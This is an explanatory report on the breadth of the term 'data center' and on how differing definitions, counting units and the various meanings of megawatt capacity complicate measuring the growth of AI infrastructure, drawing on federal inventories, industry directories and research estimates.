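# What the term "data center" covers, and how its breadth complicates measuring the growth of AI infrastructure

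## What kinds of facility are called data centers

A data center is a place that houses computer servers, their storage and network equipment, and the machinery that powers and cools them. Organizations have run data centers for decades. Email, bank records, streamed films and cloud storage depend on them, and so do the AI systems whose growth has made data center construction a public issue. Companies now build single sites that draw as much electricity as a city, and governments, utilities, investors and researchers want to know how fast construction is going. Some count facilities, while others add up megawatts, electricity used, dollars spent or chips installed. All of these measures depend on what counts as a data center, and the term covers a very wide range of facilities.

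US federal law defines data centers broadly. The U.S. Code's *Energy efficiency for data center buildings* section, which Congress enacted in the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, covers any facility that mainly contains equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information, and that uses environmental controls to keep the equipment in working conditions. The facility may be "a free-standing structure" or part of a larger one. The definition sets no minimum size and applies regardless of who owns the equipment or what it computes. It therefore includes both an office closet with a few servers and its own air conditioner and a campus of warehouses. This breadth did no harm to Congress's purpose, which was to set up a voluntary energy-saving program, because small facilities can also waste electricity. The same section counts anyone who buys data center services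 as a "data center operator", so a landlord and a tenant can both be operators of the same building.

Other definitions exclude smaller facilities. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence et al., 2026), the yearly survey by the industry research group Uptime Institute, leaves out server closets and IT rooms because they lack the features of a dedicated facility, though the organizations surveyed run about a tenth of their computing work there. Pew Research Center's *What we know about energy use at U.S. data centers* describes data centers as large buildings, and the South Dakota Legislature's *Definition of data center* (2026) requires a peak demand of at least 10 megawatts. A hospital's server room therefore counts as a data center under the federal wording but not under the other three definitions.

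### Power and energy

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which equipment uses electricity. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million and a gigawatt (GW) a billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, 100 MW can power about 80,000 American households.

Energy is power multiplied by time, and is usually measured here in megawatt-hours (MWh). A facility that draws a steady 20 MW uses 20 × 24 = 480 MWh in a day and about 175,000 MWh in a year of 8,760 hours. If it averages half that power over the year, it uses about 88,000 MWh, but its owner will still call it a 20 MW site. The megawatt figure describes how much power a site can draw, and may refer to any of several kinds of capacity. News reports often confuse it with the energy the site actually used, which is measured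 in megawatt-hours.

### The common types

Most descriptions of the industry use some version of the six types below. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study requested by Congress, divides facilities into nine types. The floor areas in the table come from the report's averages. Rack density is the power that one cabinet of equipment draws. Donnellan and colleagues do not split their density results by type of facility, so the last column is only a rough guide.

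| Type | Who owns and uses it | Typical size | Main purpose | Rack density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | One organization, for itself | From a closet to a whole building; dedicated rooms average 2,700 sq ft | Internal records, software, email | Often 4–5 kW |
| Colocation | A landlord; tenants bring their own equipment | 11,000 sq ft on average | Space, power and cooling for rent | Depends on the tenant; often under 10 kW |
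| Hyperscale | A major cloud or AI company, or a developer building for one | 30,000 sq ft per module, with many modules on a site | Cloud services, internet platforms, AI | About 10 kW for new ordinary servers; far more for AI |
| Edge | Telecom, cloud and other companies | Often under 150 sq ft | Fast responses close to users | Low; sometimes a single rack |
| Cryptocurrency | A mining company | Varies widely, up to hundreds of MW | Earning digital coins | Seldom quoted; machines often stand on shelves |
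| AI | Cloud companies, AI developers, specialist landlords | Often hundreds of MW; the largest exceed 1 GW | Training and running AI models | Roughly 120 to 230 kW for recent Nvidia racks |

In a colocation building, the landlord provides the shell, electrical supply and cooling, and the tenants own the computers. No one party necessarily knows everything about the building. The landlord, for example, can read the electricity meter but may not know what the computers are doing. Edge sites hold a small amount of equipment that a telephone company or cloud provider puts near its customers to reduce the delay caused by distance.

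Cryptocurrency mines are hard to classify because they are large rooms full of computers that need heavy cooling, but the computers only repeat one narrow calculation to earn coins. Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* (2026), a tracker built from permits and utility filings, includes them. Shehabi and colleagues estimated their electricity use in a separate chapter, and *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the update to that study, leaves them out.

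AI data centers are used for training, which teaches a model from huge amounts of data, and inference, which runs the finished model when somebody uses it. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of site with conventional data centers. It describes a conventional data center as having tens of thousands of servers and drawing up to 100 MW, with a load that rises and falls smoothly over the day with its users' activity. Inference sites follow the same daily pattern but draw hundreds of megawatts. Training sites range from hundreds of megawatts to a planned 10 GW, and their demand can jump by tens or hundreds of megawatts within a second because thousands of chips work in lockstep on one job. For a grid operator, the load from a training site is therefore more like that of a steel mill than that of a conventional data center.

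These types overlap because their names describe different things. "Enterprise" and "colocation" refer to ownership, "hyperscale" mostly to size, "edge" to location, and "cryptocurrency" and "AI" to the work being done. A building that Meta owns and fills with its own servers meets the definition of an enterprise data center, though people in the industry wouldn't call it one. Stargate Jupiter, a campus under construction in New Mexico, fits several types. Cleanview lists Stack Infrastructure, a company that develops data centers for others, as the firm behind it, while the Stargate name belongs to OpenAI's building program. The site could reasonably be classified as colocation, hyperscale or AI, but in a table that treats those types as mutually exclusive, it can appear under only one.

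### What "hyperscale" means

"Hyperscale" causes the most trouble because it appears in almost every account of the AI build-out and has at least two meanings. The Congressional Research Service, citing industry analysts, reports a size-based definition of at least 5,000 servers, at least 10,000 square feet and a power rating above 100 MW. Cleanview defines the term by customer, counting a campus as hyperscale if its developer built it for a cloud or AI giant such as Microsoft, Amazon or OpenAI. Cleanview adds that these sites tend to draw hundreds of megawatts, but doesn't make that part of the definition. A glossary from the MIT Energy Initiative (2023) covers both senses, defining a hyperscale data center as one with at least 5,000 servers and a "hyperscaler" as a large cloud provider that owns a network of them.

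The size definition's power threshold is much harder to meet than its server threshold. The Congressional Research Service also cites a measurement of a server system with eight advanced AI chips, which drew about 7.9 kW while training a large model. Five thousand of those systems would meet the server threshold but draw only about 40 MW, and ordinary servers draw much less. When a site must meet all the conditions, the 100 MW threshold therefore determines nearly all of which sites qualify. Bashir and colleagues report that data centers from before the AI boom were typically under 100 MW, so many of the cloud sites that made the term familiar would not qualify today.

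A 40 MW building that a developer leases to Microsoft would be hyperscale by customer but too small by power. A bank's own 150 MW campus would be hyperscale by power but not by customer. Both rules have some merit. Classifying by customer is often more practical for outsiders, who can find out who a building is for but cannot count the servers inside. But the customer can change, so a half-built colocation hall can become hyperscale when a new tenant signs a lease, even though the building itself is the same.

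Berkeley Lab's estimates suggest how much the choice of categories can matter. In 2016 the laboratory estimated that hyperscale facilities had held 24% of US servers in 2014. In the 2024 report, Shehabi and colleagues put the 2014 share at 8%. Between the two estimates, the laboratory replaced categories based on size and ownership with ones that matched new data from IDC, a market research firm. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the new categories and how much from better data. The broader trend is more certain because it combines the disputed categories. Hyperscale and colocation facilities together held 20% of servers in 2014 and 74% in 2023.

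### Racks and cooling

In almost all of these facilities, the servers sit in racks, metal cabinets about the height of a door. The most common rack has drawn 4 to 5 kW for more than a decade, and about three in ten of the operators Donnellan and colleagues surveyed still gave that range for their typical rack. The average of all the answers passed 11 kW for the first time in 2026, mostly because of a small number of new sites. Without the facilities whose typical rack exceeds 30 kW, the average is 7.8 kW, up slightly from 7.5 kW the year before. Three quarters of the surveyed facilities have no rack of 30 kW or more.

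The newest AI racks draw far more power than common ones. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has begun full production of its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) and 36 conventional processors in one rack. Supermicro, which builds server systems, has published a set of designs, *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, that provides cooling for 227 kW per rack. This design figure is about fifty times the power of a common rack, though average use will be lower. Racks of the previous generation, Blackwell, drew up to about 120 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a 600 kW rack called Kyber for the second half of 2027, Data Center Dynamics reported. Kyber has since been delayed,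 reportedly to 2028, because of a circuit board problem, according to James (2026) in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*.

Part of the fiftyfold rise in power per rack comes from the chips. The Congressional Research Service gives maximum ratings of 150 to 350 watts for recent server processors and 350 to 700 watts for advanced GPUs, about twice as much. The rest comes from fitting more chips into each rack. When many GPUs train one model, each computes a share of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others. A GPU waiting for data draws power without doing useful work. Shorter connections are faster, so designers put as many GPUs as they can into one rack, wire them to work as a single machine, and have them share power supplies and cooling.

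Air cannot easily carry away that much heat. A small server room uses an air conditioner much like a domestic one, and larger conventional halls blow chilled or outside air past the racks. In the new systems, liquid flows through metal plates that sit directly on the chips, picks up the heat before it reaches the room, and carries it to equipment that releases it outdoors. Vera Rubin is the first Nvidia system with no air cooling, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge*. Its liquid can enter the rack at 45°C. Outdoor air is nearly always cooler than that, so for much of the year the heat will leave through something like a car radiator, and the compressors that make conventional cooling so costly can stay off. Nvidia also put twenty times more energy storage into the rack than before, to smooth the sudden swings in power demand.

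Floor area used to give a fair idea of how much computing a data center held, but it now gives a poor one. A hall with 1,000 ordinary racks at 4.5 kW each draws 4.5 MW. The same power would run about twenty Vera Rubin racks, which would fit in a corner of the hall. Supermicro's basic unit is a 5 MW block with 1,152 GPUs, or only sixteen of these racks. Much of the design work goes into the pipes, pumps, cooling towers and electrical gear around them.

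Not every dense rack runs AI, though. When Donnellan and colleagues asked respondents what was driving their densest equipment, 59% named ordinary business software such as databases, while 21% named training generative AI models and 21% named running them. AI and scientific computing were the main drivers only above 50 kW.

### PUE

Some of the electricity that enters a data center runs the cooling or turns into heat in transformers and backup batteries instead of powering computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. If the servers, storage and network equipment use 100 MWh in a day and everything else uses 45 MWh, the PUE is 145 ÷ 100 = 1.45. A facility with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.

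Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers in 2024 drew an average of 1.45 times the power their computers used, and that facilities serving AI equipment averaged 1.145 times. These estimates come from a model checked against industry-reported figures, and real cooling systems often perform worse than designed. Still, the gap is large enough to matter when comparing sites by total power. Of every 100 MW that enters a facility, about 69 MW reaches the computers at the national average, compared with about 87 MW at an AI facility.

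The average PUE depends on how facilities are weighted. Donnellan and colleagues weight every facility in their survey equally and get 1.52. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights facilities in proportion to their size and gets 1.36. This second figure describes the average megawatt rather than the average building, and it has been falling faster because the biggest sites are also the newest and most efficient.

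Another limitation of PUE is that it treats all the energy that goes into a server as useful. A hall full of idle machines can therefore have an excellent PUE, even though Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws about 20% of its rated power.

### A closet, a building and a campus

Rough figures for three sites, all data centers under the 2007 Act, show the range. The first is a closet in a law office, with two racks that draw 5 kW each. The Congressional Research Service gives 2 as a typical PUE for rooms under 150 square feet, so the closet draws about 20 kW in all. It probably holds a file server, a backup drive and the switches that connect the office to the internet.

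A colocation data center rents space to separate tenants, which might include a bank, a hospital and a cloud company. One that draws 20 MW uses a thousand times as much power as a 20 kW facility. At the national average power usage effectiveness (PUE), about 13.8 MW of the 20 MW reaches the tenants' equipment, enough for nearly 1,800 racks at 7.8 kW each. This is a medium-sized facility by current standards. Uptime Institute's *2026 Global Data Center Survey* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed sites with at least 30 MW of capacity for IT equipment doubled from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2026.

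A 1 GW campus uses as much power as fifty 20 MW buildings or 50,000 server closets of 20 kW each, enough to supply around 800,000 households. If it is an AI site, it contains very few kinds of equipment in very large numbers. Two hundred of Supermicro's 5 MW blocks, which total 1 GW, would hold about 230,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. Nvidia's figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 MW, for a site on its DSX platform, would give 400,000. The likely number of GPUs therefore varies by a factor of 1.7 even when the power and chip model are fixed.

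Cleanview listed two US campuses with more than 1 GW of power capacity in operation in December 2026: SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 1,836 MW, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, at 1,032 MW. Neither is finished. Companies build a campus one building after another, and New Carlisle is due to reach 2,202 MW.

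## The case for counting facilities, and why the counts disagree

The simplest way to measure the build-out is to count the data centers, and many local decisions depend on that count. A planning board votes on buildings at a particular address. In the November 2026 elections, people in at least 38 American jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centers, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026). For someone deciding how to vote on such a measure, the number of sites in the county and a map of proposed ones are more useful than a national total of megawatts or dollars.

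A list of addresses can answer many questions about location that data on company spending or chip sales cannot. For *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, Seets and Radde (2026) of the Pew Research Center combined census data with an industry directory called Data Center Map. They found that 38% of Americans live within 5 miles of an operating data center, and another 4% live that close only to a planned one. Urban areas have 87% of the operating sites, but 67% of the planned sites are in rural areas and 39% are in counties that have no data center yet.

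Addresses are also easier to find than most other facts about a data center. Large buildings show up in satellite images, and developers need permits to build them. Cleanview uses the permits to start each entry and the images to check whether work has begun. Power figures are much scarcer. Data Center Map's *About our Data* reports that 12,634 of the directory's 13,525 listings worldwide (93%) have coordinates, but only 5,010 (37%) have a figure in megawatts. A count can therefore include nearly every listing, but anyone adding up megawatts has to omit most listings or guess their power.

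Some operators hide their locations. Yglesias (2026) points out in *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers* that Amazon will not give the exact addresses of its big cluster in Northern Virginia, for security reasons. American law also doesn't require operators to register their sites in a central database, so every private list has gaps.

### National counts

Published totals for the United States run from a few hundred data centers to more than a million. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) identified 403 hyperscale sites. Cleanview listed 1,571 operating buildings in December 2026. The regional figures that Seets and Radde took from Data Center Map in February add up to 3,068 operating data centers. The *United States Data Center Market* page of Baxtel, another industry directory,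 listed 4,792 facilities in May. Lei and colleagues (2024) estimated the number of small and medium-sized enterprise data centers at about 1.4 million.

| Source | Date | Total | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidi and colleagues | May 2024 to April 2025 | 403 | A hyperscale facility with a capacity in the tens of megawatts |
| Cleanview | December 2026 | 662 | A campus with operating buildings |
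| Cleanview | December 2026 | 1,571 | An operating building |
| Data Center Map, as used by Seets and Radde | February 2026 | 3,068 | A building, or one or more rooms in a building, with at least 10 cabinets |
| Baxtel | May 2026 | 4,792 | A facility, probably including those under construction |
| Lei and colleagues | 2024 | About 1.4 million | A small or medium-sized enterprise data center |

Cleanview's two totals describe the same places. Dividing one by the other gives about 2.4 operating buildings per campus.

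Cleanview's and Data Center Map's counts differ by about 1,500, partly because they treat shared buildings differently. If ten colocation companies each run a separate hall in one building, Cleanview counts one data center, while Data Center Map lists the building once as a "parent" and counts the halls as ten facilities. Data Center Map's method follows how operators sell space, which makes sense for a directory they use to advertise. Data Center Map also includes some very small sites, whereas Cleanview concentrates on hyperscale and AI facilities. A site with ten cabinets, for example, would draw only 45 kW at a common 4.5 kW per cabinet. Neither company publishes figures that show how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

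Cleanview counts more future projects than Data Center Map, although it counts only about half as many existing data centers. It had 604 buildings under construction and 3,064 planned, for a total of 3,668, more than twice the 1,556 in Data Center Map's regional figures combined. Different counting rules probably explain much of this reversal. Data Center Map counts a campus as one facility when it doesn't know how many buildings the campus will have, while Cleanview counts individual buildings. The figures are also ten months apart, with new projects announced in between, and the companies may define "planned" differently.

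Baxtel's higher total seems to include unfinished sites as well as operating ones. Its figure of 323 sites for Amazon combines 256 operating and 67 under construction, and it calculates its totals for Microsoft, Meta and Google the same way. Its regional figures show 630 sites under construction across the country. If the national total also includes these, about 4,160 of the 4,792 facilities are operating, which is still a thousand more than Data Center Map lists. Baxtel's list of facilities also includes at least one whole campus, run by Equinix in Ashburn, Virginia, so a facility in its count is not always a room or a building.

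Guidi and colleagues get a low number because they count only sites that pass three tests. The operator must be a large cloud or internet company, or a landlord that serves such companies at scale. The site's capacity must reach the tens of megawatts, and its footprint in satellite images must look like a large modular facility. The sites they counted average 39.9 MW, so many of them would fail the 100 MW threshold that the Congressional Research Service cites for "hyperscale". The list is also incomplete. When the researchers compared it with international energy data, they found that their sites account for between 56% and 82% of the electricity that US hyperscale facilities use.

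The 1.4 million figure is about 450 times Data Center Map's total, and it is an estimate, since no directory lists server rooms in ordinary offices. According to GlobalSpec, an older federal survey found data centers in only about 97,000 commercial buildings, or 2% of the total. Both figures could be right only if those buildings averaged fourteen data centers each, which is hard to believe. More likely, many respondents did not think of a closet with a few servers as a data center.

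### Cleanview's jump from 751 to 1,571

In June 2026, Cleanview (2026) listed 751 operating data centers in the United States. By December its total had more than doubled, to 1,571. A chart of the two figures would appear to show 820 data centers opening in six months.

Cleanview's own yearly series rules that out. The series covers operating buildings with a known opening year, and it rises from 500 at the end of 2016 to 1,427 in 2026. That is an average of about 93 buildings a year, so adding 820 would take nearly nine years.

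Most of the jump comes from a change of unit. The June entries look like whole sites. They include a 7,200 MW project by Nexus in Hill County, Texas, and a 6,000 MW project by Nscale in Mason County, West Virginia, both of which appear in December as campuses with somewhat different capacities. The totals for unfinished projects also nearly match, with 1,106 planned projects in June and 1,103 campuses planned or under construction in December. The 751 should therefore be compared with the 662 operating campuses in December, which is a fall of 12%.

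The fall probably reflects changes in how Cleanview compiles its data rather than a wave of closures. In June, it had two entries for Fermi America in Carson County, Texas, and grouping buildings into campuses would merge pairs like that. Cleanview also seems to have revised its coverage or its capacity figures. Two of the largest operating entries in June belonged to companies known for cryptocurrency mining, IREN (750 MW) and Riot Platforms (700 MW). Neither is among the ten largest campuses in December, even though the tenth has only 558 MW and Cleanview still tracks cryptocurrency mines. Because both the unit and the entries changed, a growth rate cannot be calculated from the two totals.

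### Where one data center ends

Yglesias, a political commentator, planned an article on whether the United States was building more data centers than in earlier years, but gave it up because he could not find out how many it had built in 2025. One of his examples of the difficulty is in Loudoun County, Virginia, where the Japanese company NTT has two data centers, VA-1 and VA-2, with a Greek restaurant and a concrete-coating business between them. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, is usually called one data center, even though some of its buildings are farther apart than NTT's two. Yglesias doubts that it matters whether NTT has two smallish data centers or a single large one.

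The definition of a data center changes the count. Under Cleanview's rule, NTT's VA-1 and VA-2 buildings are two data centers, and New Carlisle is several data centers on one campus. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images and permits, would count New Carlisle once. It defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that are near each other, share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run specialized AI hardware. Its rule of thumb for "near" is less than 10 km, though it sets no hard limit. Epoch would also count NTT's two buildings as one data center if they ran AI hardware.

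An advantage of Epoch's approach is that a company's expansion onto the next plot doesn't count as a new data center. But Seets and Radde found that nine in ten American data centers have another within 5 miles (about 8 km), so distance alone would merge most sites with their neighbors. Epoch keeps neighboring sites separate unless they share an owner or operator, and that can change without any construction. If NTT sold VA-2 to a company that ran it separately, there would be two data centers under Epoch's definition instead of one.

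Some databases record facilities in several units. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *IM3 Open Source Data Center Atlas*, which uses the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, stores points, buildings and campuses in separate layers, so a campus can appear in one layer and its buildings in another. A site that straddles a county line has a row for each county, with the same identification number. This helps planners see what stands in a given county, but adding up the rows counts some places more than once.

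### Which state has the most

The choice of unit and size also changes the ranking of states. Virginia has more data centers than Texas in most sources, but its lead varies widely.

| Source | What it covers | Virginia | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seets and Radde | Operating facilities | 398 | 296 |
| Cleanview | Buildings operating, under construction or planned | 950 | 881 |
| Guidi and colleagues | Operating hyperscale facilities | 142 | 22 |
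| Epoch AI | Large AI sites | 7 | 15 |

Virginia has more than six times as many hyperscale facilities as Texas by Guidi and colleagues' rule, but about half as many AI sites by Epoch's. Other states' ranks differ even more between counts. Oregon ranks second for hyperscale facilities, with 56, but ninth in Data Center Map's count of operating facilities of all kinds. Pennsylvania is third in Cleanview's ranking and eleventh in Seets and Radde's, although both include planned buildings.

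Yglesias ran into the same problem when he compared Pew's chart of states with one from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. Pew counted data centers, while the Manhattan Institute added up gigawatts of capacity. Virginia had more than double the Texas figure in the Manhattan Institute's chart, a much wider lead than in Pew's. Yglesias guessed that Texas must have smaller data centers on average. Guidi and colleagues' figures show the opposite for hyperscale sites, which average 30,000 square meters in Texas and 18,000 in Virginia. The Texas sites also use about 40% more electricity each. Small colocation sites could still pull the Texas average down. But Yglesias also notes that the two charts used different data and that the Manhattan Institute used a looser definition of a planned data center, which could account for much of the gap.

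### The federal inventory

US federal agencies have counted their own data centers several times under different definitions, which comes close to a natural experiment. In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending, began a campaign to close surplus data centers. The original estimate was about 1,100, but by July agencies had found 2,094. Federal News Network reported two explanations. Automated tools might have missed servers that cost less than $2,500 or had no network address, and the government had refined its definition since the campaign began.

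OMB's total kept climbing, from 3,133 in December 2011 to more than 7,000 in July 2013. Nextgov's *OMB underestimates data center numbers* reported OMB's explanation that the definition now included smaller server setups and that agencies had become better at finding the data centers they had. A spokeswoman said the higher figure was "not an increase in the actual number of data centers".

The change still upset OMB's plans. Its goal had been to close 40% of the total, which was 1,253 of the original 3,133 but would be 2,800 of the new 7,000. By July 2013 agencies expected to close 968 by the end of 2015, which was 31% of the old total but only 14% of the new one. Their progress looked less than half as large because more server closets had been counted.

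In August 2016 OMB settled on a very broad definition of a data center as any room with at least one server providing IT services. *Data Center Optimization* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives totals of 5,607 for that month and 5,916 for August 2018. By August 2016 agencies had also reported more than 4,300 closures, which exceeded the entire 2011 inventory, yet thousands of their data centers were still open.

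In June 2019, OMB reversed course and redefined a data center as a purpose-built, physically separate space with at least one rack of computers and its own backup power or cooling. It told agencies to stop reporting rooms not designed as data centers. GAO gives totals under both definitions for the start of fiscal year 2019. Agencies expected to have 4,907 operating data centers under the 2016 rule but reported 2,727 under the 2019 rule, so the new definition cut the count by 44%.

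GAO's 2020 report put the number of data centers that disappeared in this way at "over 2,000", while the 2021 edition of its *Data Center Optimization* put it at about 4,500. The first figure matches the drop in operating sites from 4,907 to 2,727, a difference of 2,180. The second counts entries that, between May 2019 and August 2020, agencies removed from their inventories, which included sites that had already closed.

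*The Current State of the Data Center Optimization Initiative* (Stratton and Newkirk, 2021), a Berkeley Lab report, puts the August 2018 inventory at 12,166 entries. Agencies had closed 6,250 of them, which leaves the 5,916 that GAO gives as operating. They planned to close another 1,009 by the end of September, which would leave exactly 4,907. More than nine in ten of the closed sites were small or improvised rooms of the type that OMB later dropped, so most of the 4,500 removals were probably entries for rooms that no longer operated. GAO's analysis fits this, since it found only 842 unreported data centers that agencies intended to keep running. It does not break down the rest, and agencies may also have closed some of the 2,180 in the meantime.

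OMB and GAO disagreed about dropping the small rooms. OMB argued that consolidating them cost a lot and saved little. GAO replied that an attacker might get into government systems through any room with servers, a risk OMB itself had cited in 2016 as a reason to include the small ones. Some of the 842 rooms also weren't small, since 43 had at least 1,000 square feet and 13 had more than 5,000. It is reasonable to ignore a closet with one server when the goal is to save electricity, but the closet may matter as much as a large hall for security, so an auditor has good reason to want the longer list.

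### Counting with a fixed rule

People who defend counts can accept all this and reply that the level hardly matters, because a count that sticks to one rule will still show where data centers are and whether their number is rising. *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025), from the market research firm Synergy Research Group, counts the large data centers that hyperscale companies operate around the world. Their number doubled in the five years to the end of 2024, or about 15% a year. Their total capacity doubled in less than four years, or at least 19% a year, because new sites were bigger than old ones, so the count showed that capacity was growing but understated how fast.

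Coverage has to stay fixed along with the rule, and often it doesn't. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) covered 75 sites on August 4, 2026, and the group covered 99 by late November. Epoch adds sites as it verifies them, so the increase of 24 includes both new construction and older sites it had only just verified. Cleanview's yearly series counts today's operating buildings by the year they opened, so it omits any that were running in 2016 but have since closed. This makes the early totals too low and overstates growth. The series also omits 144 operating buildings because Cleanview doesn't know when they opened.

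Almost every practical count leaves out small rooms. If Lei and colleagues are right, a directory with 3,000 entries misses more than 99% of the country's data centers. But Shehabi and colleagues estimate that small rooms held only about 15% of US servers in 2023, which makes the omission look much less serious. Leaving them out barely affects a map of large-scale computing, and a planning board is unlikely ever to hear about an office closet. Including them would make the national total useless for tracking the AI build-out, because a 1% drop in the number of small rooms would outweigh several thousand new buildings.

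Facility counts are harder to defend as a measure of growth over time. Hyperscale and colocation facilities came to house most of the country's servers between 2014 and 2023, partly because organizations moved their computing out of their own server rooms. When a hospital closes its server room and rents space in a colocation building, demand for large data centers rises even if the hospital does no more computing than before. A count of large facilities over those years therefore combines relocation with growth in computing, with no way to separate the two. Relocation should matter less after 2023, because only about a quarter of servers were still outside these facilities that year.

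## The case for counting megawatts, and what a megawatt can mean

The worst problem with counting facilities is that a server closet and a gigawatt campus each add one to the total. Adding up megawatts instead weights them by size, so overlooking a thousand 20 kW closets lowers the total by only 20 MW. The total also doesn't depend on where one data center ends and the next begins. NTT's two Virginia buildings have the same combined power whether a directory lists them as one data center or two.

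Developers and property analysts use megawatts for the more practical reason that a hall often runs out of power before it runs out of floor space. CBRE (2026), a real estate company that tracks data center markets, describes this problem in older air-cooled halls that owners convert for AI. Designers planned these halls for racks of 3 to 10 kW, but a rack of GPU servers can draw 100 kW, so a few dense racks take most of the power and part of the floor stays empty.

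Landlords therefore price space by the kilowatt. *North America Data Center Report* (Batson, 2026) puts the average rent at the end of 2025 at $141 per kW per month, plus electricity, for tenants taking more than 20 MW. At that rate, a tenant reserving 30 MW would pay about $4.2 million a month before electricity. Batson heads data center research at JLL, another real estate company. According to CBRE, more American leases now make tenants pay for at least 60% to 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less.

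Grid planners care about a site's maximum power draw because their lines and transformers have to carry it. Two sites can use the same amount of electricity in a year and still need different connections if one runs steadily and the other in bursts.

These are good reasons to measure power, but people use "megawatts" for at least six different quantities. At a single site, the largest can be more than four times the smallest.

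### Six figures for one site

Suppose a cloud company has finished the first of three identical buildings on a campus, and that building's electrical equipment can supply 100 MW to its computers. A news report about the site could give any of the figures in this table.

| What the figure describes | Megawatts | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Average draw | 84 | 70% of facility capacity |
| IT capacity | 100 | Given |
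| Facility capacity | 120 | IT capacity × a peak PUE of 1.2 |
| Backup-generator capacity | 30 to 120 | Depends on how much of the site the owner backs up |
| Interconnection capacity | About 168 | Average draw ÷ 50% |
| Facility capacity at full build-out | 360 | Three buildings of 120 MW |

IT capacity is the best guide to how many servers the building can run. Smith and colleagues call it "nameplate capacity", but Guidi and colleagues use "nameplate" for the maximum power of the whole facility, including cooling and electrical losses. If peak PUE is 1.2, a "100 MW nameplate" therefore means 100 MW for computers in Smith and colleagues' study but about 83 MW in Guidi and colleagues'.

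Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts between the two quantities with a simple formula:

facility capacity = IT capacity × peak PUE

Peak PUE is the facility's maximum power divided by its IT capacity. Ordinary PUE is an average over a period, usually a year, and tends to be lower because designers have to provide enough cooling for the hottest afternoon with every server busy, and much of that equipment barely runs on a cold night. At the hypothetical site, cooling and electrical losses might take 20 MW at the peak and average only 7 MW over the year, while the computers average 77 MW. The peak PUE would be 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2 and the annual PUE 84 ÷ 77 = 1.09. Google reported the same annual average, 1.09, for its data centers in 2025. An engineer who sized the site's power supply with the annual figure would provide 109 MW, 11 MW less than the site needs at its peak.

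Unless it has evidence about a particular site, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for facilities owned by hyperscalers and 1.4 for all others. At 1.4, the hypothetical building would need 140 MW. These defaults are judgments. Epoch expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than average PUE, yet its 1.4 is a little below the 1.44 average it cites from Uptime Institute for sites of at least 30 MW. The 1.4 default may still be reasonable for new AI sites, which are more efficient than the older ones in Uptime's survey. Across the 99 sites Epoch covers, estimated IT capacity is 15.7 GW and facility capacity is 20.4 GW, a ratio of 1.3.

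Interconnection capacity is usually higher still, because owners request a margin above what they expect to need. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about 50% of their interconnection capacity on average, because of backup requirements and maintenance, but they warn that the evidence is thin. They use the same 50% to convert their 2030 electricity forecast into gigawatts. At that rate, a site with an average draw of 84 MW would have 168 MW of interconnection capacity. The 50% is an estimate for the whole country, so a single large site might well request less, and a campus with its own power plant may not request any. Utilities also don't need to add a megawatt of power plants for every megawatt of interconnection capacity, so the total of interconnection requests is a poor estimate of the generation the country needs.

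Backup generators interest outsiders because diesel engines need air-quality permits, which are often public and list the number and size of the engines. Forty-eight generators of 2.5 MW could power the whole 120 MW building during an outage. An owner willing to let most of the computing stop might install only twelve, or 30 MW, and anyone who read facility capacity off that permit would underestimate it by a factor of four. According to Epoch, backup capacity often matches a site's peak power but is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

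A full build-out figure also counts buildings that don't exist yet. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that operators will eventually use only 25% of the power planned for campuses above 100 MW. Sources also use different time horizons. Cleanview lists Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 6,500 MW when complete, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects 1,632 MW of IT capacity there by 2028.

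Average draw is lower than facility capacity because servers are idle some of the time and equipment needs maintenance. Epoch puts it at 60% to 80% of capacity for large AI sites, or 72 to 96 MW in this example. Guidi and colleagues tried four values between 48% and 70% for hyperscale sites in general and chose 58% as their central case, which would give about 70 MW here. In slides on Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, co-author Sarah Smith (2025) warns that a site's nameplate capacity may not indicate its consumption.

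Property analysts sometimes compare data center capacity with electricity consumption without adjusting for utilization. Batson compares the 35 GW under construction in North America with the annual electricity consumption of the UK or Italy. Running at full capacity all year, 35 GW would use about 307 million MWh, roughly as much as either country. At 60% to 80% of capacity, it would use 184 to 245 million MWh.

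### Three campuses, measured twice

The table compares Epoch's late November 2026 estimates of IT capacity at the largest American AI campuses with Cleanview's December 5 figures for operating capacity.

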